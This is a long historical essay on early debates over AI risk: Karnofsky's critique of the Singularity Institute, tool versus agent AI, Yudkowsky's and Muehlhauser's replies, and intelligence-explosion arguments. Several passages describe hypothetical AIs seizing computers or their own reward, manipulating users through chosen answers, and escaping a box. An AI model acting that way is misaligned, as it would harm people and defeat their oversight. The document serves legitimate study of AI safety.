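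Karnofsky told the interviewees he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity, but he doubted that the Institute had the right team or approach. It had few of the things that would impress an outsider, such as patents, scientific publications or commercial products. The interviewees offered Flare as an example of something that could have been impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something useful in a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. The interviewees replied that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI might help somebody else build an unfriendly one first.

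This worry was reasonable. In 2017, Google researchers designed a type of neural network called the transformer for machine translation, and it became the basis of today's language models. But the Institute's caution left donors unable to tell whether it was withholding dangerous insights or had none.

### Karnofsky and Tallinn

The interviewees named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of their two biggest supporters, and Karnofsky proposed to talk to him. Tallinn had spent several days asking people around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a record of their 10 May phone call and the emails they exchanged until late June.

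Tallinn estimated a double-digit percentage chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone. He compared himself to a terminally ill patient, who looks for a cure even if the time is not ideal for finding one. Karnofsky thought the Institute's research was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet existed. He expected people working with specialised AI programs to learn far more about intelligence before anyone built an AGI, and then to quickly produce better versions of the Institute's work.

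Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. He found the framework of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI "sufficiently vague" that he thought the concepts probably wouldn't apply to whatever happened. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and their attempts to defuse it might be the steps most likely to set it off. Clearer definitions alone would not have satisfied him, because even a precise definition can fail to fit the machines people end up building.

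Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions could not simply report its predictions. He sketched a short program that works out what the user wants, goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. He saw nothing in these steps that would make the program rewrite itself or seize more computers.

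Tallinn distrusted the prediction step. He asked what would stop the program from doing damage while answering a very hard question, and he complained that Karnofsky had hidden every potential problem inside one function. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without carrying them out, and that a computer could run the same procedure on better hardware.

Tallinn's better objection was that such a program would not stay harmless for long, because anyone could write a simple "master" program that asks it what to do and then does it. His example was a master program that repeatedly asks which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that his program would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about an owner who used it to design weapons and take over the world. He argued that an owner this greedy would ignore research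 on Friendliness, so the Institute's work would not help.

They also disagreed about whether the program could improve itself. Karnofsky thought it might invent superweapons and cure every disease without finding a better way to predict, because evolution had needed millions of years of trial and error to produce the human method of prediction. Tallinn answered that there were probably many easy improvements left, because evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking.

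In his last summary, Tallinn described Karnofsky as more than 99% sure that three things would all happen: the first AGI would only report information, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. For all three to be 99% likely together, each would have to be about 99.7% likely given the others. Tallinn thought the chance of all three was less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

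Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, since he thought specialised AI would most likely make the Institute's work obsolete before any AGI appeared. Tallinn was also asking for too much certainty. A donor who is 80% sure that some research will be useless can reasonably give to another charity. The donor needs to be nearly certain only if any chance of success, however small, justifies the gift. Murray's group had told Karnofsky in February that they rejected this reasoning.

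### The case in six steps

In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project open to charities of every kind, so GiveWell could no longer say that the Institute fell outside its scope. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell still had no plans to recommend the Institute. Amodei and Kruel were among those who commented on his draft. By then he had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, including the debate with Hanson, and had talked at length with the Institute's supporters.

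Because he knew of no short summary that set out the Institute's case, Karnofsky (2012) wrote his own:

1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years somebody will create an AGI vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) and will try to make that number as high as possible.
3. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world for this purpose, and people will not be able to stop it.
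4. Its utility function therefore has to be reasonably in harmony with what people want. If it is, the AGI will improve the world; otherwise it will essentially wipe out humanity, or do something worse.
5. Without great care, the utility function will not be in harmony with what people want, because the things people value are a tiny part of everything that is possible.
6. It is therefore crucial to develop a theory of Friendliness, which its developers could use themselves or pass on to other AI projects.

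Goertzel had done much the same in 2010, with four premises. Karnofsky's version is easier to examine because its second step includes the assumption that the AGI will have a utility function at all. Karnofsky thought the argument skipped important steps. He had long attributed this impression to his own ignorance, but stopped doing so because nobody he talked to could clearly answer his main objections.

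### A "Friendly" AGI would still be dangerous

Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that the Institute builds a vastly superhuman AGI, writes what it believes to be an airtight argument that the AGI's goals are Friendly, and has a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He put the chance of a disaster at more than 90% if the Institute then switched the AGI on.

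Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that even after decades of work, cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or a gap in their definition of "secure". A proof of Friendliness would be harder, and researchers would not have decades to improve their methods. Karnofsky added that the programmers might write down their values correctly but find that those values lead to catastrophe, or that the AGI might have good goals but a flawed picture of the world. His underlying reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

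He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%, but plausible assumptions give a similar figure. Suppose the design has twenty parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and a mistake in any of them is fatal. The design then has about a 12% chance of working and an 88% chance of failing. The Institute could hardly object to the assumption that small mistakes are fatal, because its own case for Friendliness theory depended on it.

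### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had neglected a safer kind of machine. He gave the example of Google Maps, which is much better than he was at planning routes. It considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If he doesn't like the result, he can change the settings or ignore it. He called such a program a tool, and a program that acts on its own result an agent. The two differ only in the second line of their instructions:

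| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work out which route to the airport scores best | Work out which route to the airport scores best |
| 2 | Show the driver the route, the expected time and the alternatives | Drive the car along the route |

If programmers can separate the two lines, they can choose which version of the second to write. Karnofsky thought the lines could be separated in nearly all existing software and expected the same of an AGI. A tool AGI could help people think through the problem of Friendliness and test a utility function before they gave it to any agent. It would also have no reason to deceive them, because neither line instructs it to bring about a result in the world.

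He distinguished this from an "oracle", an AI that answers questions, which the Institute had discussed. As he understood those discussions, an oracle was an agent with its own goals that people had locked in a box, as in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments. A tool would have no goals that gave it a reason to escape. He found almost nothing in the Institute's publications on why an AGI would have to be an agent. A paper by Steve Omohundro, which supporters often recommended to him, simply defined an AI as a system with goals.

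### Why he found the arguments too vague to rebut

Supporters of the Institute had several different answers about tools. Some told Karnofsky that an AGI would emerge from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. Others said a tool would have to act in order to collect the data it needed. Still others thought people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did.

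He replied to each of them. A tool could stop after a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement. It could work with the data it had and tell its user when it needed more. If greedy people were going to build agents in a race for power, the world needed security measures to stop them, because they would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness.

These answers lead to different conclusions about what the Institute should do, and it had not said which it would defend, so refuting one would not have been enough. Karnofsky did not claim to have shown that the Institute's work was worthless, because he found its arguments "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible". The terms were clear enough in most of the steps. The arguments were vague mainly because they left out a premise, the reason for expecting an agent with a utility function.

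### An unlikely scenario

The third objection was that the Institute's scenario required many particular things to happen together. Specialised programs already beat people at a growing number of tasks. Friendliness theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before these programs had changed the world or taught people much more about AI. Even after such a jump, programmers might not treat "intelligent" and "friendly" as separate qualities. The programmers of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had apparently judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so making it intelligent may have been enough to make it useful to people.

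Karnofsky estimated a chance of over 90% that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He also estimated that a Friendly design would fail more than 90% of the time. Together, these estimates imply less than a 1% chance that the theory would both matter and work.

He also mentioned more familiar doubts, such as whether an AGI would attack people or negotiate with them. He argued that humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, but have not managed it, and might prefer an honest deal if mosquitoes could make one. He said he would have found the Institute's case strong if these had been the only objections. He concluded that its research would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

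### The organisation and the theft

Karnofsky also judged the Institute as an organisation. He thought it seemed to believe that its people were unusually rational, and he saw no good evidence for this. He enjoyed the Sequences but did not think they showed that their author was rational, just as good essays on basketball do not show that the writer can play. He thought this belief made the Institute worse at taking criticism, because when outsiders rejected its arguments, it tended to conclude that they were less rational instead of improving the arguments.

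He had asked in 2011 for better endorsements and still did not see them. Supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he found no public statement in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views, and he got the impression from their talks at the Summits that they disagreed. He also complained that the Institute had set few goals by which anyone could measure it, and that its staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory.

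Karnofsky also raised the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the Institute, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. He considered it a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation from the Institute of what had happened or the status of the case.

Bad bookkeeping was relevant to donors because they could not check the Institute's research themselves and had to rely partly on the competence of its staff. The handling of money was one of the few things an outsider could judge, though it was not evidence about how an AGI would behave.

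### "But if there's even a chance"

Many supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered because the future could contain so many people that even a tiny chance of saving it would make the Institute the best charity in the world. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging. In the standard example, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magical powers to harm an astronomical number of people if you refuse. If you multiply the harm by any probability above zero, a large enough threat always outweighs the loss of your wallet.

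Yudkowsky had introduced the term, and both he and Vassar rejected the argument. In an email conversation published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky parodied his talks with LessWrong readers. In the parody, he tells them he finds the case weak, and they answer that there is still a chance. When he points out that even Yudkowsky rejects this argument, they demand to know what probability he gives to people colonising the stars. Karnofsky wished they had instead said that they had been examining MIRI closely themselves.

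Karnofsky thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause. He advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund for later use, because withholding donations would give the Institute a reason to improve. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser had seen a draft and already accepted most of the complaints about the organisation's past. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he also wrote, "I agree that SI's arguments are often vague." He quoted the blogger Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson. After filling the gaps with his best guesses, Hallquist still "ended up with very little". Muehlhauser said he knew the feeling. He listed the papers and guides he had been writing to fix this, and explained that writing out hundreds of arguments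 precisely took a lot of time and money.

He said the staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the Institute's leaders had at times been quite irrational about running an organisation. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from the Institute had ever asked for their advice. The Institute had since consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly.

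Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AI would be extremely hard to build, and added other difficulties, such as the risk that the AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of the world. But he still supported the mission, because he thought that not trying would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI. In his view, the first objection therefore depended on the second. Unless tools offered a safer path, he argued, Karnofsky had shown only that Friendliness theory would reduce the danger by a limited amount, which was what the Institute had always said. This is correct as far as it goes, but it leaves out the third objection, that the theory might turn out to be irrelevant and so not reduce the danger at all.

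Muehlhauser answered that the Institute's case did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most of the work in the economy, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that research should start now because it can improve the odds that they do. This version is more plausible than the six steps because it assumes less, but for the same reason it gives less support to any particular research programme. Karnofsky replied that the broader an organisation's mission is, the more confident a donor has to be in its people, because there are fewer specific results to hold them to.

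### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered only the objection about tools. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he argued that "show the user a plan" sounds safe in English but much more alarming when somebody tries to write it as mathematics. Google Maps has too many possible routes to check them all, so it uses shortcuts, which partly determine the route it finds. An AGI looking for a cure for cancer would have vastly more plans to search, so its answer would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted.

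The user would not always understand the answer either. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If an AGI recommends a DNA sequence, people may be unable to confirm that the resulting protein does what the AGI predicts. The programmers could tell it to prefer plans that people understand and predict correctly, but Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him, accurately, that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

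This was Yudkowsky's best point. Karnofsky had assumed that displaying a result is easy, as it is for a road map. When a plan is too complicated for people to check, somebody has to decide what to show them, and a machine that chooses its words for their effect on the user is influencing the world through that user. However, the example applies only if the machine selects its answers by what the user will do next, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. It shows that a tool is easy to build badly, but not that a well-built one is as dangerous as an agent.

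Yudkowsky was less convincing on why the Institute had not discussed tools before. He listed prominent people who had thought about AI without proposing tools, including I. J. Good, Vinge and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. This is a fair defence against a charge of negligence, but it does not explain why an AGI would have to be an agent. He had a good reply to the claim that nearly all software works like Google Maps. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory without asking permission and factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker, because people leave humans out of a process whenever their advice is not worth the trouble of getting it.

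He also denied that tools would make the Institute's work useless. Whatever people built, he argued, they would need specialists who could read a design's equations and see what it would do. One such design was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter realised after some discussion with people from the Institute that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward.

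Yudkowsky thought that anyone choosing between the two designs had to understand what people gain when a machine routes its plans through a human. He wrote that he had thought about this a good deal but had made little progress in stating the answer precisely. Without a precise answer, neither man could say how much safer a tool would be.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

GiveWell kept talking to the Institute after it became MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

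By early 2015 Karnofsky had decided that the danger was real. In 2016 he published a long account of his reversal, and summarised it in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). By then he was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell.

The most important reason was that the experts with strong counterarguments did not seem to exist. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky learned that many AI researchers had never thought seriously about the Institute's concerns, or were afraid of looking foolish if they discussed them. He expected researchers to ignore or ridicule Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but it attracted a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms of the book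 unconvincing, and none of the researchers he came across used his distinction between tools and agents.

This removed his main reason for distrusting the Institute, but it was weak evidence that the Institute was right, because experts who have not examined an argument can neither refute nor confirm it. The reversal also supports his old complaint about vagueness. He wrote that Bostrom's message was very similar to MIRI's but "more clearly and carefully stated". Bostrom's readers were willing to consider these ideas once somebody set them out properly.

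After learning more about the technology, Karnofsky also thought that reinforcement learning might make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Large neural networks are very hard to interpret, whereas the tools he had proposed were supposed to let people see how they reached their conclusions. He still thought tools had some potential, but he now saw a greater risk that they would be impractical. Finally, MIRI had improved its operations and become more focused, which addressed some of his criticisms of the organisation.

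### What the spread of agents shows

By 2026 AI companies were selling agents that search the web, write and run programs, and work on a task for hours. Most are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers run the model in a loop in which it outputs a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next step. This is very close to the master program that Tallinn described in 2011.

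Tallinn and Yudkowsky were therefore right that people would not stop at tools. Companies released agents while their own researchers were still working out how to make them reliable, whereas Karnofsky had expected developers to connect an AI to the world only when they were very confident that this was safe. The companies had the motive Yudkowsky pointed to, since an assistant that has to wait for a person at every step saves less work.

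Karnofsky was right that the two lines of instructions can be separated. The same language model can answer a question in a chat window or act on its answer in a loop, and chatbots with very broad knowledge were widely used before agents worked well. An AGI is not an agent by definition, although Omohundro's paper assumed it was, so Karnofsky had good reason to ask for an argument. He also suggested that people would drop particular steps of human review as the machine proved reliable, and many coding agents now let users do this by approving some kinds of commands in advance.

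His prediction about specialised programs has been less accurate. He imagined, for example, an AI that was superhuman only at philosophy and would quickly make the Institute's research obsolete. The systems that changed the field were general, and they arrived before any machine had determined what goals to give them.

The evidence on the value of Friendliness theory is mixed. Developers train a network on enormous amounts of text and then reward answers that people rate as helpful, rather than writing a utility function and proving that it is Friendly. This is similar to what Karnofsky said about Watson. As he predicted, the theory that the Institute hoped to supply has had little use so far. But the problem it was meant to solve, getting a powerful system to pursue what people want, has not turned out to be meaningless, and by 2015 Karnofsky considered it a real risk.

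Companies and their customers chose agents for their usefulness, so the spread of agents does not show whether tools are safer or how much protection people gave up when they stopped approving each step.

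## 2012–2013: The argument is written out and the Institute is renamed

In 2010, the most careful version of the argument came from outside the Institute. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), which grew out of the philosopher David Chalmers's talk at the 2009 Summit, set out the argument as a series of short deductions. Chalmers thought a speculative thesis gains from this treatment because opponents can see which premise they have to deny and what denying it would commit them to. The Institute published two texts of its own in 2012 and 2013.

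### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
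3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest, or active prevention.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument. In an essay carried by IEET, he complained that Chalmers "consistently refused" to define the three terms, and that the proviso about defeaters covered anything that might get in the way. The published paper addresses both complaints by defining the terms and counting something as a defeater only if it stops intelligent systems from using an ability they already have. Chalmers saw that if every possible obstacle counted, the conclusion would be almost trivial.

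He was less exact about timing. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. He preferred to say "centuries" because it made the premise conservative, but it also made the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods cannot easily be extended. Chalmers pointed out that reproduction creates intelligent people, but getting better at it does not make their children more intelligent. Similarly, a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. A learning algorithm, however, can usually be improved. He expected that people would either find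 such a method directly or use emulated brains to look for one.

The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers supplied the assumption Good had left out, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the starting level. In his example of how the thesis might fail, the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

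Chalmers gave little evidence for the thesis. He observed that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing important. He also noted that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, because it can succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it.

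To avoid relying on a single quantity called intelligence, he restated the argument in terms of two abilities. The first must amplify itself, as programming might if better programmers can write still better programmers. The second is whatever people care about, such as doing science or waging war, and it must rise along with the first. Good's paragraph leaves this last requirement implicit, but it might not be met, because a machine could become an extraordinary programmer without becoming much better at politics.

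Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thought a lack of motivation was more likely than anything else to prevent an explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, or the AI+ might decide not to build a successor. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

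Chalmers's paper drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had told his critics was the weakest part of the argument.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote the Institute's own short summary, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", for an academic collection published by Springer. The paper argues that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will follow and produce vastly superhuman AI. It also argues that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

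They also listed what they would not defend. They told no detailed story about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. They did not assume that Moore's Law would continue, that better hardware would automatically bring better software, that progress in AI would speed up, or that an intelligent machine would be conscious. The list distinguished the Institute's case from Kurzweil's more clearly than its earlier publications had, and it showed that several objections had never applied.

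For the first claim, they weighed things that could delay AI, such as running out of easy discoveries, against things that could speed it up, such as larger datasets. For the second, they relied mainly on the advantages of a digital mind, which can run on more and faster hardware, copy itself, and edit its own code. The third combines the idea that human values are too complicated to capture in a simple instruction with the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and protect itself.

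One reader of *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import’*, a post asking for comments while the chapter was under peer review, called the chapter among the clearest and best argued papers on the subject. The editors of the collection printed a response by Hanson. Supporters now had a single document to link to, whereas nobody had found one for Goertzel in 2010.

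The chapter is clear partly because it claims less. "Could destroy" is much weaker than "almost sure to destroy", the phrase Goertzel remembered Salamon using with his students. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to justify research, but not enough to justify telling everyone else to stop work until they have a proof of safety. Muehlhauser and Salamon also didn't put numbers on "substantial" and "good".

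### What Yudkowsky meant by cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky took up the assumption that the commentators on Chalmers had neglected. He used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the thinking ability an AI gains when it applies its existing ability to making larger, faster or better-designed minds. He compared three possibilities, using the multiplication factor from his 2008 nuclear analogy.

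If the factor is well below one, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose an amount of work *w* improves the AI only by log(*w*), and the AI then adds this gain to its next effort. If *w* is a million, the first round yields about 13.8, and reinvesting it raises that figure by one part in a million. In that case, people might build copies of John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve little more than one, so the extra copies would not be worth building.

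A factor slightly above one gives a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If the factor is well above one and each round of reinvestment is short, the result is an explosion.

He used Fermi's reactor to show why the length of each round matters. About 0.6% of its neutrons arrived late, and without them the neutron multiplication factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the other neutrons alone had produced the reactor's actual factor, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. An AI that needs a new chip factory for each improvement has to wait years, while one that rewrites its code or rents more computers may wait only hours. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, compounded, grows more than six-thousandfold in a year,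 far more than one that returns a hundredfold once a year.

His main evidence for a high factor came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees', which he took to mean that extra thinking was still worthwhile. Otherwise, a more efficient brain design should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy.

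This is good evidence against a world in which every gain requires exponentially more effort. But nobody has a scale for comparing the two steps in intelligence, so the fossil dates cannot give a value for the factor. Natural selection also improved these brains from the outside, while Yudkowsky needed to know what happens when a mind improves itself. He answered that if steady pressure from a process as inefficient as evolution produced steady gains, researchers who became smarter with each gain ought to accelerate. That is plausible if a software designer's problems get harder at about the same rate as evolution's, which he could only estimate.

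Computer chess provided some measurements. By his figures, Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. The comparison shows that better software can matter more than better hardware, though human programmers made the improvements.

Hanson had objected in 2008 to untested abstractions, and Yudkowsky now answered him with an argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When governments accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and employers changed their expectations and the relationship broke down. Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters have to model the causes behind a pattern, because a change in those causes can destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that growth curves from a world in which people do all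 the research could break down in the same way. This is a strong reason to distrust Hanson's forecast, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's own model of the causes is accurate, and he conceded that the model made only "vague qualitative predictions".

As an improvement, he proposed that each side write down its assumptions as growth curves, so that anyone could calculate what followed from them, and then say which historical facts ruled out which curves. Other researchers could combine the remaining curves and work out probabilities. He left this as an open problem and expected it to yield a few yes-or-no answers rather than a timetable.

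Yudkowsky also argued that a superintelligence might discover possibilities that people have never thought of, so no one can be sure what it could not do. Nobody could test this argument, and he admitted that an argument which is impossible to defeat is insensitive to reality. He put it last and said that his case did not depend on it.

### A worked illustration

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns. It is an illustration and not Yudkowsky's own model:

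dI/dt = cI^k

Here *I* is an AI's ability to improve AI, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast that ability grows. The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and the exponent *k* describes how strongly present ability affects growth. (In the nuclear analogy, *k* was a different quantity, the multiplication factor.) If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year, the results are as follows.

| Exponent | Ability after one year | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 |
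|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 2.25 | 18 years | 61 years |
| *k* = 1 | 2.7 | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| *k* = 1.5 | 4 | 1.8 years | 1.94 years |

The three cases might be hard to tell apart during the first year. With *k* at 1.5, ability becomes infinite after two years, which in practice means it grows until it meets a physical limit. With *k* at 0.5, the first row of the table, it keeps growing forever, but by a smaller percentage each year. Diminishing returns therefore don't have to produce a ceiling, although they do in Yudkowsky's fizzle.

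The old argument about computers that design faster computers fits the same equation. If chip speed *s* doubles after each fixed amount of research, and the researchers run on the chips, then d*s*/d*t* is proportional to *s*², so *k* is 2. Yudkowsky wrote an equivalent equation but did not consider it a realistic estimate.

Anyone who gives a value for *k* also has to say what *I* measures. Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points a year. If *I* is the program's rating, it grows by the same amount every year, so *k* is 0. But each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the program's odds grow by about 78% a year, and *k* is 1 if *I* is the odds. Chalmers had noticed this problem with logarithmic measures.

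### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*) that Chalmers and his successors had not justified their assumptions about growth. They expect AI to become many times more intelligent than any human within years or months. Thorstad thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence, and people should consider it unlikely until someone provides it.

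Riley Harris, who summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several of its reasons. Discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. By one leading estimate, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only an enormous increase in spending kept Moore's Law going. AI also depends on many components, and the slowest can hold back the rest. Energy, money and physics impose further limits. Exponentially better hardware has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and the prediction of protein structures.

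Thorstad also finds the Turing example weak. It shows at most that a small difference in ability once led to a large difference in results, but Chalmers needs this to happen at every stage of the explosion. It also relies on confusing intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design the first computer. Both criticisms are right. Chalmers had allowed that the thesis need only hold for some range of systems, but that range would still have to extend from humans to superintelligence.

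The argument from harder discoveries is less damaging than it looks. If chip speed doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Productivity therefore fell roughly as speed to the power of 0.19. Now suppose that computers take over the research, and that the amount of research grows in proportion to their speed. The percentage growth rate is the amount of research times its productivity, which gives

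ds/dt = c × s × s × s^(−0.19) = cs^1.81

The exponent falls from 2 to about 1.8, which is still well above 1. One reply to Harris made the same general point, citing Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) on how growth can accelerate without limit despite strong diminishing returns. Thorstad's figure for chips is a good answer to the belief that constant effort produced Moore's Law, a mistake he finds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would die out.

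Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. Suppose experiments and construction that nobody can speed up take a tenth of today's research time. Even if everything else became instantaneous, research would go at most ten times as fast. Chip speed would then double about every ten weeks, but the pace would not keep accelerating. Another respondent argued that intelligent systems find ways around bottlenecks, since none had stopped AI from surpassing people at chess and Go. But a program can practise those games inside a computer, while a chip designer has to wait for the factory. Software research is closer to chess than chip-making is, although many of its experiments also need a lot of computing time.

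A defender of the paper said that Thorstad never claimed diminishing returns were decisive, only that they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that the advocates' arguments were too weak to overcome those reasons. The defender also distinguished fast growth from accelerating growth. An economy that grows by 10% every year is growing quickly, but its growth rate is not rising.

Some of this dispute came from the old confusion about what "singularity" means. One participant took the singularity hypothesis to mean that the world economy would grow more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year, while Thorstad was writing about machines far more intelligent than any human. Automating most jobs might be enough to produce that growth, but it would not show that such machines were coming.

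A critic of the paper reasonably asked what evidence short of an actual intelligence explosion Thorstad would accept. The obvious answer is measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Measuring the feedback

By the mid-2020s people were again making large claims about such a speed-up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in just a few years. Fitting a century into five years would require research to go twenty times as fast. By the reasoning above, AI would have to be able to speed up at least 95% of the work.

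In September 2026 Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In the nuclear analogy, this is a factor below one, so progress still needed outside input. The finding is evidence against the view that a self-sustaining explosion had already begun, and it is a kind of measurement that neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had for their debate in 2008.

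It is less useful for predicting what comes next. A factor below one still amplifies what people do. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, the total gain is ten times the original one. When Fermi's team withdrew the control rod in stages, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time, until withdrawing it one more foot took the reactor past the threshold. Someone watching only the neutron level would have seen a series of plateaus, but Fermi knew what was coming because he had calculated the factor. Nobody can yet do that for AI with anything like his precision. Repeated measurements would show whether the factor is rising, but improvements may also become harder to find, which could keep the factor below one.

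### What critics asked for and what they received

The new texts met some of the critics' demands in full and others hardly at all.

| What critics had asked for | What the texts supplied | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole argument in one place | Chalmers's premises; Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims | Little |
| Defined terms | Chalmers's three levels of AI; Yudkowsky's working definition of intelligence | An exact definition of a Friendly AI |
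| The premise that Good left out | The proportionality thesis; a survey of evidence on reinvestment | A measured value |
| Probabilities | Chalmers's better-than-even chance of human-level AI by 2100 | A number for an explosion or for a disaster |
| Evidence that would count against the claim | Chalmers's list of obstacles; Yudkowsky's proposal for testing growth curves | The tests themselves |
| A reason to expect an agent and not a tool | An argument that people could turn one into the other | A reason to think they would have to |
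| A comparison with other dangers | Nothing | The whole comparison |

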